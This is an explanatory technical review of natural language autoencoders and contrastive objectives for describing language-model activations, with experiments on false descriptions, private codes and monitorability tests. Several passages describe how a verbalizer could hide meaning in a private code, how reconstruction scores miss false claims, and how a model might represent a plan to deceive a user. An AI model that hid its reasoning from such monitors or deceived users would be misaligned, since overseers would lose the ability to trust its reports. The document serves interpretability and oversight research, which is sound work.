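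For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the standard GRPO algorithm, which compares descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions have reconstruction errors of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The average is 0.30, so the update makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, and the other two have no effect. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trains for 500 steps, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation.

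The reward applies to a whole description, so if a description with a false claim reconstructs the activation well, the update makes the false claim more likely along with the rest. Over many steps, claims that don't help should become less likely, but only if they take up space or make the reconstruction worse.

Within a step, the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. Over the whole run both models change, so the reconstructor can adapt to whatever habits the verbalizer develops. To limit these habits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

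β · KL(AV ‖ AV_init)

The KL divergence measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from their values at the start of reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers find that the penalty keeps the descriptions fluent.

They also use the logarithm of the error in the reward. They adopted it because Gemma-3-27B, one of their open models, occasionally produces activations of enormous length, and the logarithm reduced the influence of the resulting errors. Scaling all activations to the same length has since solved that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the descriptions were better written at the same FVE.

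Training two full models together takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### The warm start: imagined descriptions

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce descriptions that the verbalizer already writes, and a plain copy of the subject model writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off text passages at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

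Opus 4.5 receives the text but not the activation. It is prompted to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to say what such a model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. One passage, about a purge at the Korean royal court, breaks off inside the title "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing, that the narrative was moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. These are reasonable guesses, based on the text alone, about what a model would represent at that point.

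The researchers write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted the verbalizer's first descriptions to resemble the kind they would eventually need. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. To reduce these biases, they mostly used ordinary documents instead of chats, so Opus would not have to speculate about an AI assistant's thoughts, but they did not study how well this works.

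The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half what the finished NLA reaches. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The reconstructor could decode the garbled text, so training did not correct it.

### What happens when the imagined descriptions are false

Zhang and Turner (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 2026) tested how much the finished NLA depends on these guesses. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, varying only the text Claude wrote for the warm start.

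First they added a sentence to the end of every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it too. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example through metaphors about merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Zhang and Turner explain that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses tokens that could carry information the reconstructor needs.

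In the third experiment, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of their claims about the text were accurate, using 1,000 passages that were not in the training set.

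| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs end up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one makes accurate claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more accurate and the ordinary one much less accurate.

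Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how false text can reconstruct an activation so well. The first is that some of the text was true. Even when asked to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the token it comes from. They cite earlier work in which removing a description's final paragraph, which covers the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing both other paragraphs hardly mattered. When they trained an NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

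The second explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tends to describe Latin American crafts as Portuguese, for instance, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of Latin America. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

The subject model and dataset were small, and even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and Turner put the Opus NLA's accuracy at 64% for claims about themes and 24% for claims about details. The steep fall from 21% to 7.6% may therefore not occur in larger NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such fall in theirs. But the Opus NLA also has a lower FVE (0.61) than either NLA in the table, so a higher FVE is poor evidence that one NLA is more truthful than another.

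### What the descriptions let a reader predict

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using activations from two-thirds of the way through each model. The NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

The researchers used five prediction tasks with known answers to test whether the descriptions also became more informative. In one, the subject model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marks either the correct answer every time or an incorrect one every time, and the descriptions should reveal which. Other tasks include inferring a user's traits, such as gender or occupation.

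All three NLAs improved on these tasks as their FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability was there from the start. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. The researchers caution that this is not a fair test of scale, because the subject models and training budgets differed. They add that a language model given the full text would probably score well on every task. The tasks can therefore show that a later version of an NLA conveys more than an earlier one, but not that it conveys anything a reader of the text would miss.

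The reporter's writing got steadily worse during training, and its rate of false claims about the text was substantial from the start and stayed about the same. Its descriptions mostly agreed with sparse autoencoder features active at the same point, but this agreement is hard to measure because the features tend to be broader than the claims.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* follows more tasks over a longer stretch of training, averaging 12 runs on Qwen3-8B. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that:

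- The NLAs kept getting better, for most of the run, at revealing a secret word and at detecting a concept that researchers had injected into the subject model.
- They stopped improving at judging a blogger's age and at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- They got worse at naming the technique behind a silent mathematical calculation and at identifying the historical period of a book.

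The last two scores fell while reconstruction was still improving. The paper suggests that training replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. The scores that levelled off may have done so because the activations contain little more to find. In either case, the FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training.

Fine-tuning a verbalizer for a different task can also test what it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training on LatentQA's questions. All four answered questions about activations better than a plain copy of Opus given the same fine-tuning. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version from right after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Context prediction, a preliminary task that takes less compute, often worked equally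 well. The general skill of reading activations may therefore come largely from the warm start, or from any task that turns activations into text.

### Any text the reconstructor can decode

The formula for the loss contains nothing about meaning. Suppose that σ is a rule that swaps "French" and "German" wherever they occur. The verbalizer could apply σ to all its descriptions, and the reconstructor could learn to undo it. Call the new reconstructor AR′. Then

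AR′(σ(z)) = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

If the verbalizer swapped the words "French" and "German" and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstructions and the FVE would not change, but anyone who took the descriptions at face value would think that French passages were German. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can certify what a person will learn from the descriptions. The KL penalty discourages such a swap because it would move the verbalizer away from its starting point. The warm start and the penalty are therefore what keep the words in their usual meanings, but Zhang and Turner's false NLA shows that they can also preserve falsehoods.

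Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective constrains the NLA explanation z to be human-readable". They warn that during training the verbalizer might develop a private code, which they call steganography, or copy out the original text.

They tested for a private code by changing the form of the descriptions while preserving their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but those changes also remove information. None of these tests would detect the French-German swap, since a paraphrase or translation would preserve the wrong word. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* instead gave the descriptions to a reconstructor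 from another family of NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, it did worse on some comparisons, which suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor trained together had developed some private conventions.

Copying is harder to rule out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and that they train on activations from longer texts, so a verbalizer cannot copy everything. But copying a short passage may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that reads 12 neighbouring activations together reached about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.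 Its scores on the auditing tasks were no worse, so the paper does not treat this copying as a serious problem yet.

Much of a description may also contribute little to the reconstruction. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small penalty for each token made the descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015.

Šekrst and Geld think the problem would remain even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the second half could be missing or wrong without lowering the reward. If its wording does affect the reconstruction, the reward will depend on where the words move the vector, regardless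 of whether the model was deciding to soften anything. Editing a description can change what the subject model does, as in the rhyme about the carrot, but Šekrst and Geld reply that this only shows that the edited word picks out a different state. Their argument matters most for claims about the subject model's internal state, which are the hardest to check in any other way.

One remedy is to reward true claims as well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, an AI judge scores each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy against the text and several possible continuations. Using this reward for the last 50 steps of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained with the judge wrote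 "likely university setting". The judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because it has nothing to check them against.

### Why its developers use it all the same

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would probably produce a private code, but they have not seen this in their runs. They suggest that the length limit may help, because in a few hundred tokens, describing what the model is doing might convey more about the activation than quoting the text would.

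The researchers use the method mainly because an investigator doesn't need to know what to ask. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. The researchers find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to this observation. They also give more weight to unprompted claims, because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess a plausible answer from the question. An NLA receives no such hint.

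People can also read the descriptions without further analysis, and other language models can search and summarise thousands of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes, treat those themes as hypotheses, and look for confirmation by other methods. They found confirmation for the Russian reply in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not. Šekrst and Geld agree that this is sound advice when another method exists, but argue that there may be no independent check for a hidden goal that nobody deliberately gave the model.

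## Training with contrastive and likelihood-ratio objectives

The reconstruction loss compares a rebuilt vector with its target activation, without considering other activations or descriptions. A contrastive objective trains a model to distinguish matched pairs of activations and claims from mismatched ones. Under ideal conditions, the model learns a likelihood ratio, which measures how much knowing the activation changes the probability of the claim.

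Language models do sometimes ignore an input that they should use. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trained a model to write out reasoning from a question and its answer. With the ordinary likelihood loss, the model tended to ignore the answer and sometimes wrote reasoning that led to a wrong one, probably because the reasoning was so much longer than the answer. The remedy was an extra loss:

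L = max(m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

Here ℓ₊ is the average log-probability of reasoning that reaches a correct answer, ℓ₋ is the same average for reasoning that reaches an incorrect one, and m is the margin by which ℓ₊ must exceed ℓ₋ for the loss to be zero. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, had the same problem with a hidden code for solution strategies, and measured how much the code improved on the base model's predictions without it. A reporter can also have this problem, because it can predict most of the words in a report without its activation.

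### The ratio that a matching classifier learns

Take a collection of pairs in which claim c goes with activation h. Shuffle the claims among the activations to get an equal number of mismatched pairs, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A given pair turns up among the matched ones with probability p(h, c). Among the mismatched ones its probability is p(h) · p(c), because shuffling breaks the connection between h and c but leaves each of them as common as before. By Bayes' rule,

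P(matched | h, c) = p(h, c) / [ p(h, c) + p(h) · p(c) ]

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest when the classifier's output equals this probability. The raw score inside such a classifier is the log of the odds, so the ideal score is

s(h, c) = log [ p(h, c) / (p(h) · p(c)) ]

The joint probability p(h, c) equals both p(h) · p(c | h) and p(c) · p(h | c), which gives two more ways to write the same score:

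s(h, c) = log [ p(c | h) / p(c) ] = log [ p(h | c) / p(h) ]

With k mismatched pairs for every matched one, all scores fall by log k, which is easy to add back.

Suppose a claim is true in 10% of cases, and an activation raises its probability to 60%. The ratio is 6, and s is log 6, or 1.79. The classifier gives this pair a 6/7, or 86%, probability of being matched, but the probability that the claim is true is still 60%. Recovering that 60% from the score requires multiplying the ratio by the 10% base rate.

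The probability of the claim's negation falls from 90% to 40%, a ratio of 0.44. Dividing the claim's own ratio, 6, by this ratio gives the likelihood ratio p(h | c) / p(h | not c), which is 13.5. The claim's odds rise by the same factor, from 1:9 to 3:2.

An existing reporter can supply a rough version of s without any contrastive training. The estimate is the log-probability the reporter gives the claim when run with the activation, minus the log-probability it gives the claim when run without it. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines the same difference for ordinary text, to measure how much a piece of information raises the log-probability a model gives a solution. But the run without an activation may be unlike anything in the reporter's training, in which case its probabilities are poor estimates of p(c).

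### Many candidates and the ceiling of log N

The many-candidate version, called InfoNCE, presents one activation with N claims, of which only c₁ belongs to it. The loss is

L = − log [ exp s(h, c₁) / Σⱼ exp s(h, cⱼ) ]

If candidate i is the matched one, the probability of the list is p(cᵢ | h) times the product of p(cⱼ) over the other candidates. Dividing by the product of p(cⱼ) over the full list leaves p(cᵢ | h) / p(cᵢ), so the ideal score is again the log of this ratio. The score is determined only up to an additive term a(h), because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the loss.

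CLIP, a system for matching images with captions, trains by comparing every image in a batch with every caption (*Generative Models*, 2026). *More performant and scalable* (2025), which applies the method to radiology, averages two losses, one for finding the right text for each image and one for finding the right image for each text. If a reporter is trained only to pick an activation for a given claim, the leftover term in its scores depends on the claim, so the scores can't be used to choose between two claims about one activation. Training in both directions removes this problem because the leftover term can then depend on neither the activation nor the claim, and is therefore a constant.

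A model that gives all N candidates equal probability has a loss of log N, and a perfect model has a loss of 0. The difference log N − L, where L is the model's loss, is a lower bound on the average information that the claims carry about the activations. This bound can't exceed log N. With 1,000 candidates, the ceiling is 6.9 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or about 10 bits, even if the claims carry 50 bits. A million candidates would raise it only to about 20 bits, because each extra bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

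### Dividing by p(h) or comparing with the negation

Training a reporter to maximize the likelihood of an activation, log p(h | c), is the same as training it to maximize the likelihood ratio, log p(h | c) − log p(h). The candidate descriptions c all describe the same activation h, so log p(h) is the same for each and doesn't affect which one scores highest. In GRPO, the algorithm that trains the NLA's verbalizer, this term cancels when the group's average reward is subtracted.

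The likelihood under the negation, p(h | not c), differs between claims, so comparing p(h | c) with it can change which claim ranks first. Four invented claims about one activation illustrate this.

| Claim | Before the activation | After | Ratio to base rate | Ratio to negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text is in English | 98% | 99% | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| The text is part of a chat | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 19 |
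| The author is a teenager | 10% | 60% | 6 | 13.5 |
| The author is a deep-sea diver | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 10.1 |

A reporter that picked the most probable claim would write that the text is in English, which is safe but nearly useless. If it picked the claim with the highest ratio to the base rate, it would write that the author is a deep-sea diver, which is wrong 99 times in 100. Comparing each claim with its negation selects the claim about the chat, which is both informative and very likely true. However, a claim can score well on this comparison and still be false. One that rises from 0.1% to 5% has a ratio of 53 against its negation but is still 95% likely to be false, so the reporter would also need a minimum probability.

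The comparison only makes sense for one claim at a time. The negation of a ten-claim description is true if any one of the claims is false, so it hardly narrows down the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that negations are useful for oversight. Exactly one of c and not-c is true, so a monitor that gives the true one a higher score needs no threshold. This works if the score measures probability, but a likelihood score has to be combined with the base rate, as in the example of the teenage blogger.

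Hongler and colleagues give a simple form of the comparison that uses only text. They take the log-probability of a statement after a prompt that introduces it as true, subtract its log-probability after a prompt that introduces it as false, and classify the statement as true if the difference is positive. They suggest averaging over several wordings of the prompts, since the result depends on the exact wording.

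### Where the matched pairs come from

In all these formulas, p(c | h) is the probability that whoever supplies the matched pairs would attach claim c to activation h. Unless the supplier attaches every claim to exactly the cases where it holds, this differs from the probability that c is true.

Correct labels come closest to making the ratio about truth. If every activation comes with the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, the ratio shows how much the activation changes the probability that an answer is true, relative to its base rate in the training set, p(c). Using the ratio in a setting with a different base rate requires a correction. If the labels record what a person believed, the ratio is about that belief, and the human simulator from the vault example achieves the lowest possible loss.

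The input text can supply far more claims, because a language model can read the passage behind an activation and write claims about it, as Claude does for the NLA's warm start. The score then measures how much the activation reveals about the text, so a reporter can score very well by only recovering the text. A true claim that the language model seldom writes has a low p(c | h) for reasons unrelated to the activation. Shuffling also mislabels some pairs. For example, "the text is in English" will usually be true of the activation it is randomly paired with, but the training data counts the pair as a mismatch. Bauer and colleagues partly avoid relying on the visible text by asking about reasoning that the subject model has not yet written.

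The reporter's own output is readily available, but it is the least trustworthy source of claims. With this source, the ratio compares how often the reporter writes c about this activation with how often it writes c in general, so the argument about swapping "French" and "German" also applies. If σ is the swap, a scorer trained alongside the reporter can learn s′(h, σ(c)) = s(h, c) without changing any loss in this section. A scorer trained on claims someone else wrote would penalize the swap, because its training data paired "French" with French passages.

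A scorer may be ranking claims by how plausible they sound in general. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests for this with a state swap, which keeps the list of candidate concepts fixed and replaces the original activation with a different one. If the ranking stays the same, it did not depend on the activation.

### Two forerunners

In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein worked on software agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. They wanted to translate these messages into English and had no bilingual examples. Their solution was to treat a vector and an English phrase as translations of each other if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. Let x be the situation that the speaker sees. After a message z, the listener's belief is

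p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x)

The translator estimates a belief distribution for each vector from how the agents use it, and for each phrase from how people use it in the same game. It then picks the phrase whose distribution is closest to the vector's. This method compares likelihoods across situations, which serve the same role as the rival candidates in InfoNCE.

*Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment of this kind in which one agent sees which of two bird pictures has a star and has to tell the other. It also raises the objection that the agents in these games cooperate, whereas a monitor has to allow for deception. After the request "Please write me secure code", a model might represent a plan to comply or a plan to deceive the user. A translator that learned to recover the situation that produced each vector would map both plans to the same request. The objection also applies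 to any contrastive reporter whose matched pairs come from the input text.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the comparison with a negation to activations. For each question, the researcher writes one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no", and saves the subject model's activations for both. The researcher then subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, does the same for "no", and rescales each group. Without this step, a probe could succeed just by detecting which word came last. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p₊ and p₋, and its loss is

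L = [ p₊ − (1 − p₋) ]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputting 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0.25. To classify a new question, the probe averages p₊ and 1 − p₋.

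Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. However, the loss has no term for truth, so any other property that flips between the two versions satisfies it equally well. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Contrastive pairs are still in use. In its comparison of ways to get labels out of a model, including few-shot prompting, Anthropic turns each prompt into a contrastive pair for the linear-probe methods.

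### Flow-NLA: a reward based on likelihood

Flow-NLA comes close to training a reporter on the likelihood ratio. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, keep most of the NLA recipe but replace the reconstructor with a model of all the activations that a description could fit. The verbalizer's reward is then an estimate of log p(h | z), where h is the activation and z is the description. Training only compares descriptions of the same activation, so p(h) is constant and this amounts to rewarding log [p(h | z) / p(h)].

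The ordinary NLA reward is already a likelihood of a limited kind, since minimizing squared error maximizes a Gaussian likelihood. For vectors of length 1, the reward works out as

−‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 ĥ · h − 2

which, apart from a scale and a constant, is the log-likelihood of a distribution on the sphere with a single peak at the reconstruction ĥ. Such a distribution can't represent a description that fits two separate groups of activations.

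Lek and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two average to zero, as all four do. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description therefore supplies one bit of information without reducing the average error.

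Denoising makes the bit count. The new reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a · h + b · ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, and it has to work out the noise. Suppose the true activation is "right", or (1, 0), and the noisy copy, scaled back up, is at (0.55, 0.5), about equally far from "right" and "up". With noise of the strength used in the paper's illustration, the best estimate without the description is around (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. The description rules out "up", which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to less than 0.01.

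The reward adds up such errors over a range of noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ is the log of the signal-to-noise ratio a² / b², which runs from −8 to 8. A standard result about diffusion models, the image generators that work by removing noise, links this quantity to the likelihood:

log p(h | z) ≥ R(h, z) − c(h)

The term c(h) doesn't depend on the description, so it cannot affect which description scores highest. In the four-direction example with ideal denoisers, R is on average about log 2 nats (one bit) higher for "horizontal" than for an empty description.

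With almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the description. If the input is pure noise, the best it can do is predict the mean, which reduces the task to ordinary reconstruction. About 96% of the variation used to rank competing descriptions came from the middle half of the range of noise levels. An earlier version of the reward compared the activation with samples generated by the reconstructor, but Lek and colleagues abandoned it because the samples grew more alike during training.

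### Results on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored the explanations in three separate roles. In the first, it received only the explanation and answered questions about the source text, its continuation or the subject model's response. In the second, it compared each claim with the source text. In the third, it counted writing defects, such as contradictions and filler. The judge did not assess claims about hidden computation or future text.

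With ordinary reconstruction, explanations became less reliable as they became more useful. The FVE correlated with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. One Qwen explanation about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a flat rate of false claims in Anthropic's larger NLAs, so the upward trend may be specific to smaller models.

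| Subject model | Reward | Correct on text properties | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reconstruction | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Reconstruction | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Reconstruction | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
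| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA is about as informative as an ordinary NLA and makes fewer unsupported claims on all three models. But most of its claims are still unsupported, and the rate of unsupported claims mostly stays close to its level after the warm start. The new reward seems to keep accuracy from declining more than it improves it. Flow-NLA is slightly worse than an ordinary NLA at predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a user, though better for Gemma.

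It isn't clear why a likelihood reward should reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it favours predicting the activation over agreeing with the source, so it can still reward unsupported wording. They treat the improvement as an empirical finding and caution that they can't attribute all of it to the reward, because the runs also differed in other ways.

### Picking out the activation without describing it

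Every objective in this section rewards a description for fitting its own activation better than other activations, which it can do with very little true content. One experiment tested this on cycle-consistent activation oracles, a close relative of the NLA, with Qwen3-8B as the subject model. The system described each of 1,000 activations and turned each description back into a vector. Of the 1,000 originals, the correct one was nearest to that vector 95.7% of the time and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time.

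The descriptions were much less impressive. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The version trained only on English was barely better than chance at telling languages apart. When the subject model read an arithmetic problem, the description mostly contained a number such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, regardless of the answer. Yet for problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe at the same position always recovered the answer's first digit.

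Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no facts that each halve the pool. "A female character gives away some countable objects" already supplies several of them. A description of around a hundred words can hold far more than ten bits, and a contrastive loss would do little to correct the extra details, which can all be false. If the scorer already assigns the right description a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01, so changing "Sarah" to "Alice" can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

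Šekrst and Geld divide descriptions into identifying clauses, which pick out a state, and characterizing clauses, which explain what the state does. They compare reconstruction to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did. Intervening on the state can test a characterizing clause. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed a feature for Texas in Claude Haiku 3.5 and substituted one for California, the model changed its answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

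Šekrst and Geld also draw on an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text from NLA descriptions. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reward is somewhat connected to truth. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reward depends on how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims earn more reward because they tend to be closest. Both trends are noisy, and the experiment included no claims about the model's reasoning.

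They propose three conditions for accepting a report as evidence:

- An independent check, such as an intervention, must be able to refute it.
- It should list identifying and characterizing claims separately, so that readers can see which of them the reconstruction score supports.
- The amount of checking should rise with the cost of a mistake, and the error rate on checkable claims should count as a minimum for the others.

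The proposed check is to edit a characterizing clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the clause. If it does, the difference between the original and edited reconstruction vectors can be used to steer the subject model, and the resulting behaviour tests the claim.

### The line-up tests

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures the gap directly. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or the user's actions. It edited each account into up to eight fluent false versions by changing one or two claims, for example from "reality-shifting" to "time-traveling". A judge read the NLA's explanation of one activation from the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account. In an easier version of the test, the wrong accounts were true accounts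 of other conversations.

A judge can sometimes tell edited accounts from the original by their wording alone, for instance when the edited accounts all share a word that the original lacks. The paper therefore repeats every test with evidence from the wrong conversation and uses that score as a floor. The monitorability gain is the improvement over this floor with the right evidence, divided by the improvement a perfect score would give. If the floor is 0.56 and the judge scores 0.615, the gain is (0.615 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 12%.

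For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors had gains of 58 to 74% when they only had to pick the right conversation. Against the edited rivals, the judge that read the explanation had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge had gains of 92 to 100% when it read the transcript, so the rivals were not unreasonably subtle. Another monitor used the NLA's reconstructor to turn the explanation and each account into vectors, then compared the vectors. Its gain was about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, and paraphrasing the true account removed any significant gain. The reconstructor was apparently matching the wording that the account shared with its rivals.

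Other kinds of reporter did no better. An activation oracle for Gemma gave the judge a 19% gain, and the logit lens, which lists the words an activation would produce if it came from the model's last layer, gave at most 7%. The comparison puts the oracle at a disadvantage because it received only a generic request for a description, not a question about the accounts.

A monitor with the transcript can settle all of these accounts without the explanation. In another of the paper's tests, the transcript is not enough. The subject model answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint, and monitors had to judge whether its answer depended on that hint. The researcher checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little about it from any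 reporter's text. This is stronger evidence of a reporter failure than the other results, because the probe shows that the activation contained the information.

### What harder negatives would mend

The paper expects this pattern because nothing in NLA training requires a description to exclude a close alternative. Contrastive training could require it, if the negatives were close enough. The paper gives a suitable loss for K rivals:

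L = max(0, γ − s(c₀) + maxₖ s(cₖ))

where s(c₀) is the true account's score and γ is a margin. Only the highest-scoring rival counts, so the loss stays positive until the true account beats even the best of the false ones by γ.

Random negatives rarely include a text that differs from the original only in who lent the book to whom. If one text in a million does, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 texts will contain one. In the other batches, "somebody lent a book" is enough to identify the original. With a pair such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the description must always specify who lent the book.

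Some evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images, to stop it from reporting objects that aren't there. Training on pairs of images that differed only in the relevant object raised accuracy by 35.8, 7.4 and 17.6% on three test sets, compared with training on pairs of randomly matched, unrelated images. Random negatives allow the same shortcut when a model is trained to read activations, though that task may not work the same way.

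Lek and colleagues used pairs like Alice and Bob only for testing. They took 658 pairs of similar texts, wrote a question with opposite answers for each pair, and measured

log [ p(correct answer | own explanation) / p(correct answer | neighbour's explanation) ]

An explanation that states only that somebody lent a book scores zero. Ordinary NLAs' scores rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4, so they learn some fine distinctions from reconstruction. The scores stopped improving after about 200 updates, and Flow-NLA did no better than ordinary NLAs. A likelihood reward can apparently reduce false claims without helping explanations separate near neighbours, so it is worth trying harder negatives alongside that reward.

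The rise is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from lower probabilities with the neighbour's explanation. The gain from the right explanation over none grew only from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. With two possible answers, that gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the log-probability with the wrong explanation can fall without limit. Training on such a ratio could therefore reward overconfidence, so it would make sense to track the gain from the right explanation and the drop from the wrong one separately.

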